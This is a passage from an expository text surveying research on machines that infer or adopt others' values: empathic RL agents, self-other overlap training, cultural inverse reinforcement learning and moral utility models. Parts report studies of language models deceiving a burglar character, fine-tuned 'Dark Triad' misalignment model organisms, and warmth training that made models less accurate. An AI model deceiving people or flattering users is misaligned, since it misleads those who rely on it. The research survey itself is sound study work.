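An incompetent partner causes a different error. Someone who loves the radio but keeps forgetting that it is in the kitchen will go there no more often than before, and the robot will conclude that she doesn't care about the radio. A gambler who can't stay away from a slot machine will seem to value it highly. How often a state recurs depends on both what the partner wants and how well the partner pursues it, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone. The problem didn't arise in the simulation because the partner was a capable learner in a small world.

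The method assumes that each visit to a state brings a new reward, as in the simulation, but many things people want need doing only once. Even a capable partner may also come back to a state because something is wrong. For example, the robot will rate a bad boiler repair above a good one, because the owner will return to the boiler room every day after a bad repair but may not return for a year after a good one.

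The learner also has to try harmful actions repeatedly before it can find out that the partner dislikes them. This did no real harm in the simulation, but a robot that learned the same way might leave the gas on for a week to see whether its owner came home less often. That would be unacceptable, however accurate the robot's conclusions were.

Potapov and Rodionov note that such estimates should generally be rescaled, though their simulation did not need it. As with stored values, large enough bodily rewards would outweigh the estimates. The learner didn't have to detect the other agent, because the method assumes that exactly one exists and that its values are worth serving.

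## Experiments with agents built to be empathic

Potapov and Rodionov's learner had to try harmful actions repeatedly to find out whether its partner disliked them. People often skip this step by drawing on their own experience. Someone who has burned a hand on a stove will pull a child away from it, assuming that burns hurt children too. Several researchers have built agents that use similar shortcuts. An *empathic agent* estimates how things are for another agent and gives that estimate weight when choosing what to do. The designer builds in this concern for the other agent, so the experiments mainly test whether a rough estimate of another's good is accurate enough to act on.

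### Swapping places with a cat

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, based their agent on the golden rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want others to treat them. A neural network learns the value function Q from the agent's own rewards in the usual way. After each action, the program also constructs the situation in which the agent and its neighbour have traded places, and uses Q to work out how much the agent would value being there. A second network, which chooses the actions, learns a weighted average of the two:

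$$y^{\text{emp}}=\beta\,\bigl[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\,\bigr]+(1-\beta)\,\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'_{\text{swap}},a')$$

As before, r is the reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The new term, s′<sub>swap</sub>, is the next state with the two agents' positions exchanged. The designer sets β, the agent's selfishness. When β is 1 the agent is an ordinary learner, and when β is 0 it serves only the other agent, as far as it can estimate what is good for that agent.

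For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and a cat is in a robot's way. The robot gets a reward of 1 whether it drives into the cat or goes round it. Driving into the cat leads to a state worth 9 to the robot, but the robot would value being in the cat's position at only 2. Going round leads to a state worth 8 to the robot, and it would value the cat's position at 8 too. A selfish robot compares 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 with 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 and hits the cat. With β at 0.5, the totals are 5.45 and 7.7, so the robot goes round, as it would for any β below about 0.86.

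In the first experiment, a robot shares a grid with a cat that wanders at random. The robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it keeps working, up to 500 steps. In a collision, whichever of the two was above or to the right harms the other. The episode ends if the robot is harmed, while a harmed cat leaves the grid. The cat is the only danger to the robot, so a selfish robot benefits from getting rid of it.

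Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, on average over five runs. They also learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps at first, because the danger stayed on the grid. Eventually they learned to survive without harming the cat. An ordinary learner with a penalty of 100 for harming the cat also harmed it less, but the designer has to think of the cat beforehand to include that penalty.

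In the second experiment, a robot and a randomly moving human collect nine batteries. An agent's first battery is worth 1 to it, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller total value divided by the sum of the two. If the robot takes six batteries and the human three, the totals are 4.5 and 2.7, and equality is 5.4 / 7.2 = 0.75. A split of five and four gives 0.92. Equality was highest with β at 0.5. With β at 1, the robot took many batteries, and with β at 0.25 it took fewer than the human did.

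The programmers built the swap by hand. The robot normally saw only a five-by-five area around itself, but the program located the other agent even when it was outside that area and generated what the robot would see from that agent's position. The program also assumed that there was exactly one other agent to consider.

The swap also imitates the cat's point of view poorly. It calculates how valuable the cat's position would be to a robot that then acts as well as it can, while the real cat may blunder into danger. Because the two trade places, the robot also estimates the value of having a wandering cat nearby, when the real cat has a robot nearby.

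### Sockets, food bowls and ponds

Neither experiment could reveal errors in the robot's estimates of another agent's values. The cat had no rewards, and the experimenters counted harm to it as bad. They also assumed that the human valued batteries exactly as the robot did. The results show that the robot acted on its estimates, but give little evidence of how accurate those estimates would be in other settings.

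Bussmann and colleagues themselves give a counterexample. A robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat doesn't. A robot that follows the golden rule would still rate the cat's situation as excellent whenever the cat was next to a socket. With a low enough β, the robot might spend its time herding the cat there.

The opposite mistake, ignoring what another agent needs because the robot doesn't need it, is easier to overlook. A robot that gets no reward from food assigns the same value to a cat with a full bowl as to one with an empty bowl. Lowering β makes the robot give the cat's situation more weight, but it still judges that situation by its own rewards, so no value of β will make it fill the bowl.

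One possible fix is to share only negative rewards, following the "silver rule" of not doing to others what one wouldn't want done to oneself. The robot would then leave the cat alone when it is near a socket. But a robot that has learned to stay out of water would still try to keep a duck off a pond. Bussmann and colleagues also suggest learning which rewards carry over to which agents, because physical damage is bad for most bodies, while two people may disagree about whether a dish is delicious. The robot could also learn from signals the other agent gives when something has hurt it badly.

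They also mention a "platinum rule", which is to treat others as *they* would want to be treated. A robot that follows it has to find out what others want, for instance by inverse reinforcement learning, and then faces the ambiguity that the swap avoids.

### Translating one agent's likes into another's

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) keeps the learner's own values as the reference point but drops the assumption that everyone likes the same things. In its example, the learner wants green pellets and another agent wants red ones. The other agent has a red pellet to its left and a green one below it, and it goes left. The learner would go down in that position, but if the two pellets swapped colours, it would go left too. The value the learner places on going left to a green pellet then serves as an estimate of how much the other agent values going left to a red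 one.

A neural network called the Imagination Network learns to make such changes. It turns the state s<sub>i</sub> that the other agent sees into an "empathetic state" s<sub>e</sub>, and training minimises

$$(1-\delta)\,\bigl[-\ln \pi(a_i\mid s_e)\bigr]+\delta\,\lVert s_i-s_e\rVert_1$$

where π(a<sub>i</sub> | s<sub>e</sub>) is the probability that the learner, going by its own Q, would take the action a<sub>i</sub> that the other agent really took. The first term is small if the learner would act the same way in the altered state. The second is small if the network has altered little.

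Suppose the learner would go left with a probability of 0.05 in the original state and 0.8 after a colour swap that alters the state by 2 units. The loss is 3.0 × (1 − δ) for the original and 0.22 × (1 − δ) + 2δ for the swap. The swap has the lower loss if δ is below about 0.58. Above that, the network keeps the original colours, and the method reduces to the golden rule. Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that a δ close to 1 has this effect, but fairly high values worked well in their experiments because they kept walls and floors unchanged.

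The estimates are on roughly the same scale as the learner's own values, so a designer can easily add the two together. This avoids the problem of comparing Anna's and Ben's preferences about the heating, but only by assuming that different agents' values are comparable. The other agent's favourite thing gets about the same value as the learner's favourite, however strongly the other agent wants it.

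Senadeera and colleagues had the learner act on its estimates by using an earlier design, in which it maximises a weighted sum of its own reward and the reward it infers for the other agent. In two of their games, only the learner can open a door that shuts in the other agent or one of its pellets. The learner loses 1 point for opening the door and gains 10 for each pellet it collects, and it can win without opening the door. In two hostile games, the other agent can kill the learner. The learner can temporarily reverse this by stepping on a button, and it then gets 10 points for harming the other agent.

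With EMOTE, the learner won and opened the door about as often as with the earlier design, or more often. In the hostile games, it did less harm than either the earlier design or a purely selfish learner. Hand-written rules that swapped the right features led to even less harm.

The best evidence that the network found a real analogy is how it converted the button's status, which is 0 while the other agent is the dangerous one and 1 while the learner is. Without being told what this number meant, the network turned a 0 into values between 0.76 and 0.88 on average, and a 1 into values between 0.12 and 0.24. In effect, it had learned to reverse the roles, since either agent runs away when the other can harm it.

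The network also made mistakes. In one game the button lay in front of the door, and the network sometimes turned the button into one of the learner's own pellets because the other agent kept heading that way. The other agent couldn't use the button and was heading for the pellet behind the door.

EMOTE needs the other agent's observations and actions, and a separate network for each agent. Unlike the swap, it learns from behaviour, so it also needs an assumption about how well the other agent plans. It assumes that the agent pursues its goals as competently as the learner would, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observation can't confirm this.

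### Helping by widening choices

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, tried to build a helper that doesn't need to estimate what others like. Having more options makes most goals easier to reach, so the helper tries to give more choices to the agent it helps, which they call the leader. In support, they cite a theorem that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most possible reward functions tends to keep options open.

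Their simplest measure of choice counts the states that the leader can reach within n steps. A second measure also takes into account how likely the leader is to reach each one. The third, *immediate choice*, considers only the leader's next action:

$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log_2 \pi(a\mid s)$$

where π(a | s) is the probability that the leader takes action a. If it is equally likely to take any of four actions, H is 2 bits. If it is certain to take one of them, H is 0.

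In one small grid, an apple lies behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future stood on the switch, and the leader got the apple. More short-sighted helpers did nothing useful.

In a second grid, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the leader could get it without help. Some helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance because the leader would have had fewer choices inside the corridor, so the leader couldn't reach the apple. Looking further ahead solved the problem in this grid. An earlier method, *Assistance via Empowerment*, had the same problem at two of the three look-ahead settings that Franzmeyer and colleagues tried.

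They used immediate choice for two harder games. In the first, two agents can collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. The leader collected about as many apples with a helper that had never been rewarded for them as with one that shared the leader's reward. In the second, a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the helpers received the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because immediate choice gives the helpers feedback at every step, while the penalty for a capture comes rarely.

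These results are impressive for a method with no built-in information about apples or pursuers. But in both games, the experimenters calculated immediate choice from the leader's exact policy instead of having the helper estimate it by watching the leader. A household robot would not have access to its owner's exact policy.

Immediate choice is also highest when the leader doesn't care what it does. Suppose Ruth now takes tea 98 per cent of the time, and coffee and water 1 per cent each, so H is about 0.16 bits. If a helper hides the tea and she picks coffee or water with equal probability, H rises to 1 bit, so the helper gets a higher score for taking away the drink she likes. Counting the drinks within her reach would avoid this mistake, because hiding the tea lowers the count from three to two.

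A helper that accurately counts a person's options can still act against her wishes when she wants fewer of them. Someone who is giving up smoking may want her cigarettes locked away, and a helper that only widens choices would unlock them. Such a helper pursues a stand-in that serves most people's values most of the time, without inferring or adopting hers. Other researchers have machines learn altruism from people's behaviour, which requires data on how people treat each other.

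### Making a language model treat others like itself

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, changed a model's internal states instead of its rewards. They drew on brain research, which found that extreme altruists have more overlap than usual between their brain responses to their own distress and to other people's. People with psychopathic traits show less of this overlap in response to pain, and are more likely to deceive.

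In the main test, a prompt places the model in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room holds a cheap object and the other an expensive one. The model's goal in the scenario is to steal the expensive object and keep it from others. Bob asks which room the expensive object is in, and pointing him to the cheap one counts as deception.

The training used pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whom they were about. In one, the model means to steal an object and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, Bob means to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to Bob. Carauleanu and colleagues ran both prompts through the model and compared its activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons produce, at one layer. They then adjusted the model to reduce the average squared difference:

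$$L=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\bigl(A^{\text{self}}_j-A^{\text{other}}_j\bigr)^2$$

where d is the number of activations. The training never showed the model an honest answer.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | With a request to be honest | After training | Score for general ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.26, 7.30 |
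| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81, 8.40 |
| CalmeRys (78 billion) | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96, 8.50 |

The effect carried over to versions of the scenario with a different name, goal or wording. In a treasure hunt that was not part of the training, deceptive answers fell from about 100 per cent to zero for the two larger models, but hardly changed for Mistral. Carauleanu and colleagues also tested whether the models could still tell where Bob believed an object was when the models themselves had seen it somewhere else. Mistral and Gemma always could, while CalmeRys's accuracy fell from 100 to 95 per cent.

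The starting rates depend heavily on the set-up. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that Mistral's deception rate fell from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent. In the full paper, Mistral deceived Bob more often than chance only after the experimenters told it to begin its answer with "I would".

It is also unclear what the training changed. Across one type of layer in Gemma, the average gap between "self" and "other" activations stayed the same, although deceptive answers had become rare. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured another type of layer and found that the gap there had shrunk from 11 to 7.7. The models may have learned something quite narrow. A would-be thief choosing a room for himself names the one with the expensive object, so a model that answers Bob in the same way will answer honestly. Comparing the method with ordinary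 training on honest answers would have been a harder test than comparing it with a request for honesty.

Their second experiment, with simulated agents, raises a related doubt. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal. A red agent doesn't, so it follows the blue agent, which is rewarded for luring it to the wrong landmark. Carauleanu and colleagues kept this reward but also trained the blue agent's network to have similar activations whether or not the red agent was in view. Another term in the training objective kept the blue agent's movements close to what they had been. The blue agent then behaved much like one that had never had a reason to deceive.

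But an agent that ignored the red agent would also head straight for the goal, so ignoring another agent and being honest with it produce the same behavior in this game. In Senadeera and colleagues' game with the closed door, by contrast, an agent that ignored the other would leave it locked in.

The method also does not give a model anyone else's values. In the main test, the honest answer helps Bob, a burglar, and would score the same if Bob owned the house. A robot that no longer distinguished itself from a person might make coffee for itself when she wants some, the mistake Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned about. Carauleanu and colleagues want to preserve the distinctions a model needs, and they expect larger experiments to include a term that penalises the model for losing abilities.

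They also propose bringing a model's representation of its own preferences closer to its representation of the user's. That would come closer to adopting values, but the loss is symmetric, so it falls equally whether the model's preferences change to match the user's or its representation of the user's preferences changes to match its own. In the latter case, the model would be treating its user as the robot treats the cat beside the socket.

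Later training on ordinary tasks could also undo an overlap, because telling itself apart from others helps a model predict what they will do.

Work from 2026 raises the question of where in a model the "self" is. Kuhn and colleagues, whose observer uses its own networks as a starting point for modelling others, call self-other overlap "primarily intuition-driven". They point out that it depends on correctly identifying which activations represent the self and which represent the other. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) presented the same text as a message from the model, the user or the system. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the internal representations distinguished the model's own message from the other two.

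This matters for Carauleanu and colleagues' plan to use the labels "assistant" and "user" as the self and the other. Such training might have little to change in the remaining 12 models. Weakening the mark in the 13 models that have it could be risky, because a model that confuses who wrote a text may follow instructions in a document as if its user had given them.

### Reading feelings without sharing them

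Psychologists distinguish *cognitive empathy*, the ability to predict what others feel, from *affective empathy*, which is sharing those feelings. This resembles the distinction between inferring values and adopting them. Two studies from 2026 suggest that one kind of empathy can occur without the other in language models.

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned on narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic personas and then given a psychological questionnaire. The Machiavellian models scored 2.39 on one measure of affective empathy, compared with 4.64 for the original model, but their cognitive empathy score was almost the same as the original's (3.63 and 3.62). The narcissistic models rated their ability to read others higher than the original model rated its own.

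*Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) reports a similar pattern after researchers altered a model's activations without retraining it. When they instead prompted the model to play such a character, it scored 4.27 for reading emotions and only 1.83 for wanting to help. Each condition had just five trials. The empathy scores in both studies come from the models' descriptions of themselves, which may not match how they treat people.

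Training a model to express more empathy can make it less useful to its users. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmth training led models to give more wrong answers. The increase was about 3.4 percentage points larger when the user had stated a belief.

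## Experiments that infer values from human behaviour

Most of the learners described so far watched other programs, whose reward functions the experimenters had written and could compare with what the learner inferred. People's reward functions are unknown, so a learner that watches people has to be checked another way. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, had two cultural groups play the same game, measured how generously each group behaved, and tested whether the rewards they inferred reproduced the difference in generosity.

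### Giving away an onion

The game is a simple version of *Overcooked*, in which cooks make onion soup. A player puts three onions in a pot, fetches a bowl and delivers the soup for 10 points. A second cook works in the kitchen next door. In the left-hand kitchen the onions are close to the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk much further for them. The player on the left can help by leaving an onion on a square between the kitchens, but this takes time away from making soup.

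The participants were 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States. Each played three one-minute rounds with a bot but was not told that it was a bot. In the first round, the participant had the easier kitchen, and the bot asked for help whenever it walked past the square empty-handed. White participants gave away an average of 0.14 onions per soup delivered, and Latino participants 0.24. Oliveira and colleagues had expected a difference in this direction because earlier research describes Latino culture as more collectivist.

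The groups' scores overlapped a great deal, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.28, larger than the averages. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, put the difference at 0.40 standard deviations. If the scores followed bell curves, a random Latino participant would be more generous than a random White one about 61 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Ethnic group, gender, age and politics together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in sharing.

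In the second round, the participants moved to the harder kitchen, where the bot left onions on the square for a random half of them and kept everything for the rest. Back in the easier kitchen for the third round, those who had received help gave away about twice as many onions per soup as in the first round, while the others gave about as many as before. The difference between the White and Latino groups was statistically significant only in the first round. Because a minute of help changed people's behaviour considerably, the first-round figures are hard to interpret as a fixed value that each group holds.

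### From behaviour to a reward function

Oliveira and colleagues used only the first round to infer values. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short episodes, each starting when a player picks up an onion and ending when the player puts it in the pot or on the square. Players shared the onion in 476 episodes, or 16 per cent. The researchers then trained a neural network to assign a reward to each moment of the game. Its input was 18 numbers representing hand-picked features, including the player's position relative to the stove, whether an onion lay on the square, and whether the other cook was holding one.

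The program starts with an arbitrary reward function, trains a policy to maximise it, and compares how often the policy and the players reach each situation. It raises the reward for situations the players reach more often than the policy does, lowers it for those they reach less often, and trains the policy again. After many repetitions, the best policy for the learned rewards should behave much like the players.

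Oliveira and colleagues did this separately for the two groups. For comparison, they also trained one agent only on episodes in which players shared and another only on episodes in which they didn't. They summarised each reward function as a *sharing ratio*:

$$\text{sharing ratio}=\frac{\text{average reward per step when sharing an onion}}{\text{average reward per step when cooking with it}}$$

For instance, if the steps towards the square have an average reward of 0.6 and the steps towards the player's own pot average 0.8, the ratio is 0.75. The ratio measures how attractive the learned rewards make sharing, not how many onions an agent gives away.

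The agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino agent, the White agent and the agent trained only on cooking. Both groups' reward functions assigned a high value to onions in the player's own pot. The Latino group's function assigned a higher value than the White group's to an onion lying on the square and to an onion in the other cook's hands.

This order confirms that the method works as intended, but it is weak evidence that the method found people's values, because an algorithm designed to reproduce behaviour should produce a more generous agent from more generous data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that many other reward functions would fit the same play. The method infers a low value for sharing from a participant who never shared, whether that participant was selfish or did not understand that the exclamation mark on the square was a request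 for help.

The groups differed in gender balance as well as culture. Women made up 78 per cent of the White group and 52 per cent of the Latino group, and men shared more than women in the first round. Gender had twice as large an effect as ethnic group. Latino participants still shared significantly more after Oliveira and colleagues controlled for gender, age and politics, but the agents learned from the raw recordings. Part of what the Latino agent learned may therefore reflect the higher proportion of men in its group.

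### New kitchens and a donation problem

A reward function is more useful than a record of people's moves because a machine can apply it where nobody has shown it what to do. Oliveira and colleagues tested the learned rewards in six new kitchen layouts without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six. No people played in the new kitchens, so it is unknown whether either agent's ratios match what its group would have done.

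The second test replaced onions with money. An agent starts with 5 units and a poorer agent with 2. At each of 100 steps, each has expenses of 1 unit, or occasionally 2. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer one receives 2. On average, the first agent earns about 1.25 units per step and spends 1.2, so it has almost nothing to spare. The poorer agent spends the same but earns about 0.25. At each step, the first agent can give away 1 unit or keep its money.

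The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it has money and a penalty of 1 whenever its balance falls to zero. It also gets a reward whenever the other agent has money. Oliveira and colleagues set this reward at 0.08 for the White agent and 0.27 for the Latino one, based on the value of the other cook holding an onion in each group's reward function from the cooking game.

A simplified calculation shows what these numbers do. Suppose that a gift keeps the other agent in funds for one more step, but that with probability p the giver later misses the unit and spends one step with nothing. That step costs the giver 2, since it loses a reward of 1 and incurs a penalty of 1. Giving is worthwhile if 2p is less than the reward for the other agent having money:

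| Agent | Reward when the other has money | Gives if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on cooking | 0 | Never gives |
| White | 0.08 | 4% |
| Latino | 0.27 | 13.5% |
| Trained only on sharing | 1 | 50% |

In the full simulation, the Latino agent donated more often than the White one. Both tended to give when they had plenty and the other agent had run out. The results held in longer episodes and with different expenses.

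This outcome is unsurprising given the rewards of 0.08 and 0.27. The hard part of the generalisation is recognising that an onion in one situation plays the same role as money in another, and the researchers did that by hand. They treated "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource". The match is loose, because the second cook could be holding an onion from its own store rather than one it was given.

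Oliveira and colleagues didn't have people play the donation game either. They point out that if Latino participants did not give more than White ones, their agents would be culturally misaligned. This could easily happen, because people's generosity depends on the setting. They cite research in which Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when it was presented in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. The participants in the cooking game also received a flat payment of 2 dollars, so an onion was worth only points to them. The gap between the groups might have been different if soup had earned them money.

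### Is common behaviour right behaviour?

Oliveira and colleagues want a machine to learn the values of the community it works in, as children do. They argue that cultures disagree about what is acceptable, so a single code for all machines would suit some people badly. They think language models trained on text from the whole internet already have this fault. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, suggested in the University of Washington's announcement of the study that a company could fine-tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, a co-author, said that children's values are more "caught" than "taught", because children absorb them from how the people around them act.

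But what most people do may not be right, even by their own standards. On average, both groups gave away fewer than one onion for every four soups. If asked, many participants might say they should have responded to more requests for help. An agent that copies their average behaviour treats this level of giving as the standard to meet.

The consequences are worse where the common behaviour is harmful. If most landlords in a town turn away tenants of a certain religion, a letting agent's software that learns from them will do the same. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that a machine could learn prejudice this way, and they suggest filters that block discriminatory or illegal behaviour. Somebody then has to decide what to block, and they can't work that out by watching the landlords. They might use the town's laws, but then the machine would be learning from what people officially endorse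 as well as from what they do.

A single reward function fitted to a whole group can also describe none of its members. If half the group shares every onion and the other half shares none, the resulting agent will share about half the time. Even when the average is typical of a group, it predicts an individual's behaviour poorly if the groups overlap as much as they did here. A company that gave its Latino customers a more generous assistant would often be wrong about the person using it, and would be stereotyping its customers. One cooking game is also very little evidence about a culture. Oliveira and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and list among its limits that it tested only one behaviour.

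Another problem is that the agent takes the player's place and acts on the inferred reward function, so it also adopts the player's self-interest. It values onions in its own pot and money in its own account. This is appropriate for a simulation of a person, but a kitchen robot doesn't benefit from soup and should give weight to the interests of the people it works for.

### What a value means and how much it counts

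A single reward function for a group also mixes up two kinds of disagreement. People may disagree about what counts as helping or about how much helping matters. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) have a machine learn the two separately. They call the meaning of the values in a particular setting their *grounding*, and the importance an agent gives each value the agent's *value system*.

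In one example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower motorway. The driver values efficiency and sustainability, and the grounding scores each route on both. All scores are negative because they represent the time and fuel used.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
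| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability takes the motorway, even though it is the less efficient route, because the fuel saved makes up for the lost time. The city centre is the better choice only if efficiency has more than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability. Someone who sees the driver on the motorway can conclude that the ratio is below about 2.7, but can't tell which value the driver considers more important. These ratios depend on the units in which the grounding measures time and fuel.

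For longer series of decisions, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a *multi-objective* version of reinforcement learning. Each action has a list of rewards, one for every value, instead of a single number. Agent j's overall reward for action a in state s is a weighted sum:

$$R_j(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_{j,i}\,R_i(s,a)$$

Here R<sub>i</sub> is the reward for value i, which is the same for everyone, and w<sub>j,i</sub> is the weight that agent j gives to that value.

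The machine learns the rewards R<sub>i</sub> first, from comparisons. For each value, it sees pairs of action sequences together with a number between 0 and 1 that states how much better the first sequence serves that value. If A and B are the scores of the two sequences, the number is

$$y=\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A}+e^{B}}$$

For the city centre and the motorway, y is 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability. The driver's choice depends on how large the differences are, so knowing only which route is better on each value would not be enough. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the learned scores fit all the comparisons perfectly, and a chain of comparisons connects every pair of sequences, they differ from the true scores only by a harmless constant.

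The machine then learns each agent's weights by inverse reinforcement learning, in a loop like the one in the onion study. Because the rewards R<sub>i</sub> are already fixed, it only has to find a few weights for each agent.

### Firefighters and Shanghai drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses among actions such as evacuating people, containing the fire and preparing equipment. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible whatever the risk. Evacuating people from a severe fire scores high on proximity but may score low on professionalism, because it endangers the firefighter.

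After 10,000 comparisons for each value, the machine had learned the meaning of both values fairly well. It then recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters almost exactly. For a firefighter with true weights of 0.4 for professionalism and 0.6 for proximity, it estimated 0.401 and 0.601. The learned value systems also matched the true ones on more than 99 per cent of random pairs of action sequences.

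The second problem uses 714 segments of Shanghai's road network. Simulated drivers care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency, which depend on fuel, road type and travel time. The machine learned the meanings almost perfectly, and for all ten drivers it found weights that lead to the same routes, though several of the weights were wrong. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the machine inferred 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447.

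This happens because faster roads in this network also use less fuel, so a driver who wants only to save time looks much like one who also wants to save fuel. The mistake is harmless as long as faster roads use less fuel, but that may not always be true. Suppose a new road is as comfortable as the old one, saves 1 unit of fuel and takes 0.25 units more time. Under the driver's true weights, taking it changes the total by −0.67 × 0.25, or about −0.17, so the driver stays on the old road. Under the inferred weights, the change is 0.148 − 0.447 × 0.25, or about +0.04, so a car that had adopted them would take the new road. Even on random pairs of routes in the existing network, the inferred weights gave the wrong preference 5 per cent of the time.

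These tests gave the machine better information than real people could. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues calculated exactly how often each simulated agent would take each action, instead of estimating it from a limited number of journeys. They also computed the comparisons from the true scores, whereas people would have to supply rough ratings. They had tried a similar framework on real human data, but only for single decisions.

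The method also assumes that everyone understands the values in the same way. As Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out, fairness may mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal share of the work to another. They don't expect the assumption to hold in multicultural societies, which interest Oliveira and colleagues most. Where it does hold, learning weights for each individual avoids copying a group average. However, the method only infers values and doesn't specify what a machine should do when people's inferred weights differ.

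### A learner that weighs people's interests

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how children learn to balance their own interests against those of family, friends and strangers. The learner first infers how the people around it weigh one another's interests, then sets its own weights partly from theirs. Inferring other people's weights and adopting them are separate parts of the mathematics.

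The model starts from each person's welfare R, which covers whatever makes that person's life go better or worse. A selfish person cares only about their own R. Anyone else has a utility that includes other people's:

$$U_i=(1-\gamma_i)\,R_i+\gamma_i\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_{ij}\,R_j$$

The number γ<sub>i</sub> measures how much person i cares about others in general, and α<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that i gives to person j. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the utility *recursive* because each person's utility depends on other people's.

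Nobody could learn a separate α for every person they might meet, so the model derives it from a few general principles:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\varphi_{ij}+\sum_{p} w_i^{p}\,f^{p}(i,j)$$

Here f<sup>p</sup>(i, j) is 1 if people i and j stand in relationship p and 0 if they don't, and w<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup> is the weight that person i gives to that relationship. The relationships are being family, belonging to the same group, having exchanged favours, belonging to the same cooperative community, and both being people. Person i also gives themselves a weight of 1 − γ<sub>i</sub>. The term φ<sub>ij</sub> stands for personal feelings that the principles don't explain, such as love for a particular person.

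For example, suppose Clara gives a weight of 0.5 to herself, 0.3 to family, 0.1 to her own group and 0.1 to people in general. Her γ is then 0.5. She can give up 2 units of welfare to provide someone else with 8:

| Who benefits | Clara's weight α | Change in Clara's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Her brother | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5 | −1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = +1.0 |
| A colleague from her group | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | −1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 8 = −0.2 |
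| A stranger from another group | 0.1 | −1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 8 = −0.6 |

She will nearly always help her brother and usually refuse the other two. The model assumes Boltzmann rationality, and with the setting Kleiman-Weiner et al. used, she would help the colleague about 27 per cent of the time.

### Learning about a person from the group

The learner has to infer the weights from such choices. It sees only a few choices by each person, and no two choices are alike. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore use a *hierarchical Bayesian* model, in which the learner assumes that the weights of people in the same group vary around a common norm. It infers the norm and the individual weights together, so what it learns about one person helps it infer the weights of the others.

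Suppose the learner has estimated that people in a certain group give family an average weight of 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A few observed choices by a new member then suggest a weight of 0.7, with a standard error of 0.2. Bayes' rule weights each figure by the inverse of its variance, so the group average counts four times as much as the new evidence, and the combined estimate is (4 × 0.4 + 0.7) / 5 = 0.46. As the learner observes more of this person's choices, the estimate moves towards the person's own weight.

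The levels of this hierarchy are individuals and groups. It is unrelated to the hierarchy in Potapov and Rodionov's extended AIXI, whose levels describe situations over increasingly long periods.

In the simulations, a learner watched a society of 20 agents in two groups. It saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own family and group. It soon inferred their weights accurately but remained quite uncertain about the other group. It quickly worked out who belonged to the cooperative community but took longer to identify pairs of agents who exchanged favours.

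Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave the learner a great deal of help by specifying who was related to whom, who belonged to which group, and how much everyone stood to gain or lose from each decision. They also specified how reliably the agents chose the better option, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal. The model describes human learning, but they tested it only on simulated agents.

### How inferred values become the learner's own

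The rule for adopting values is that "we value the values of those we value". Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this *external alignment*. The learner L picks the weights w<sub>L</sub> that maximise

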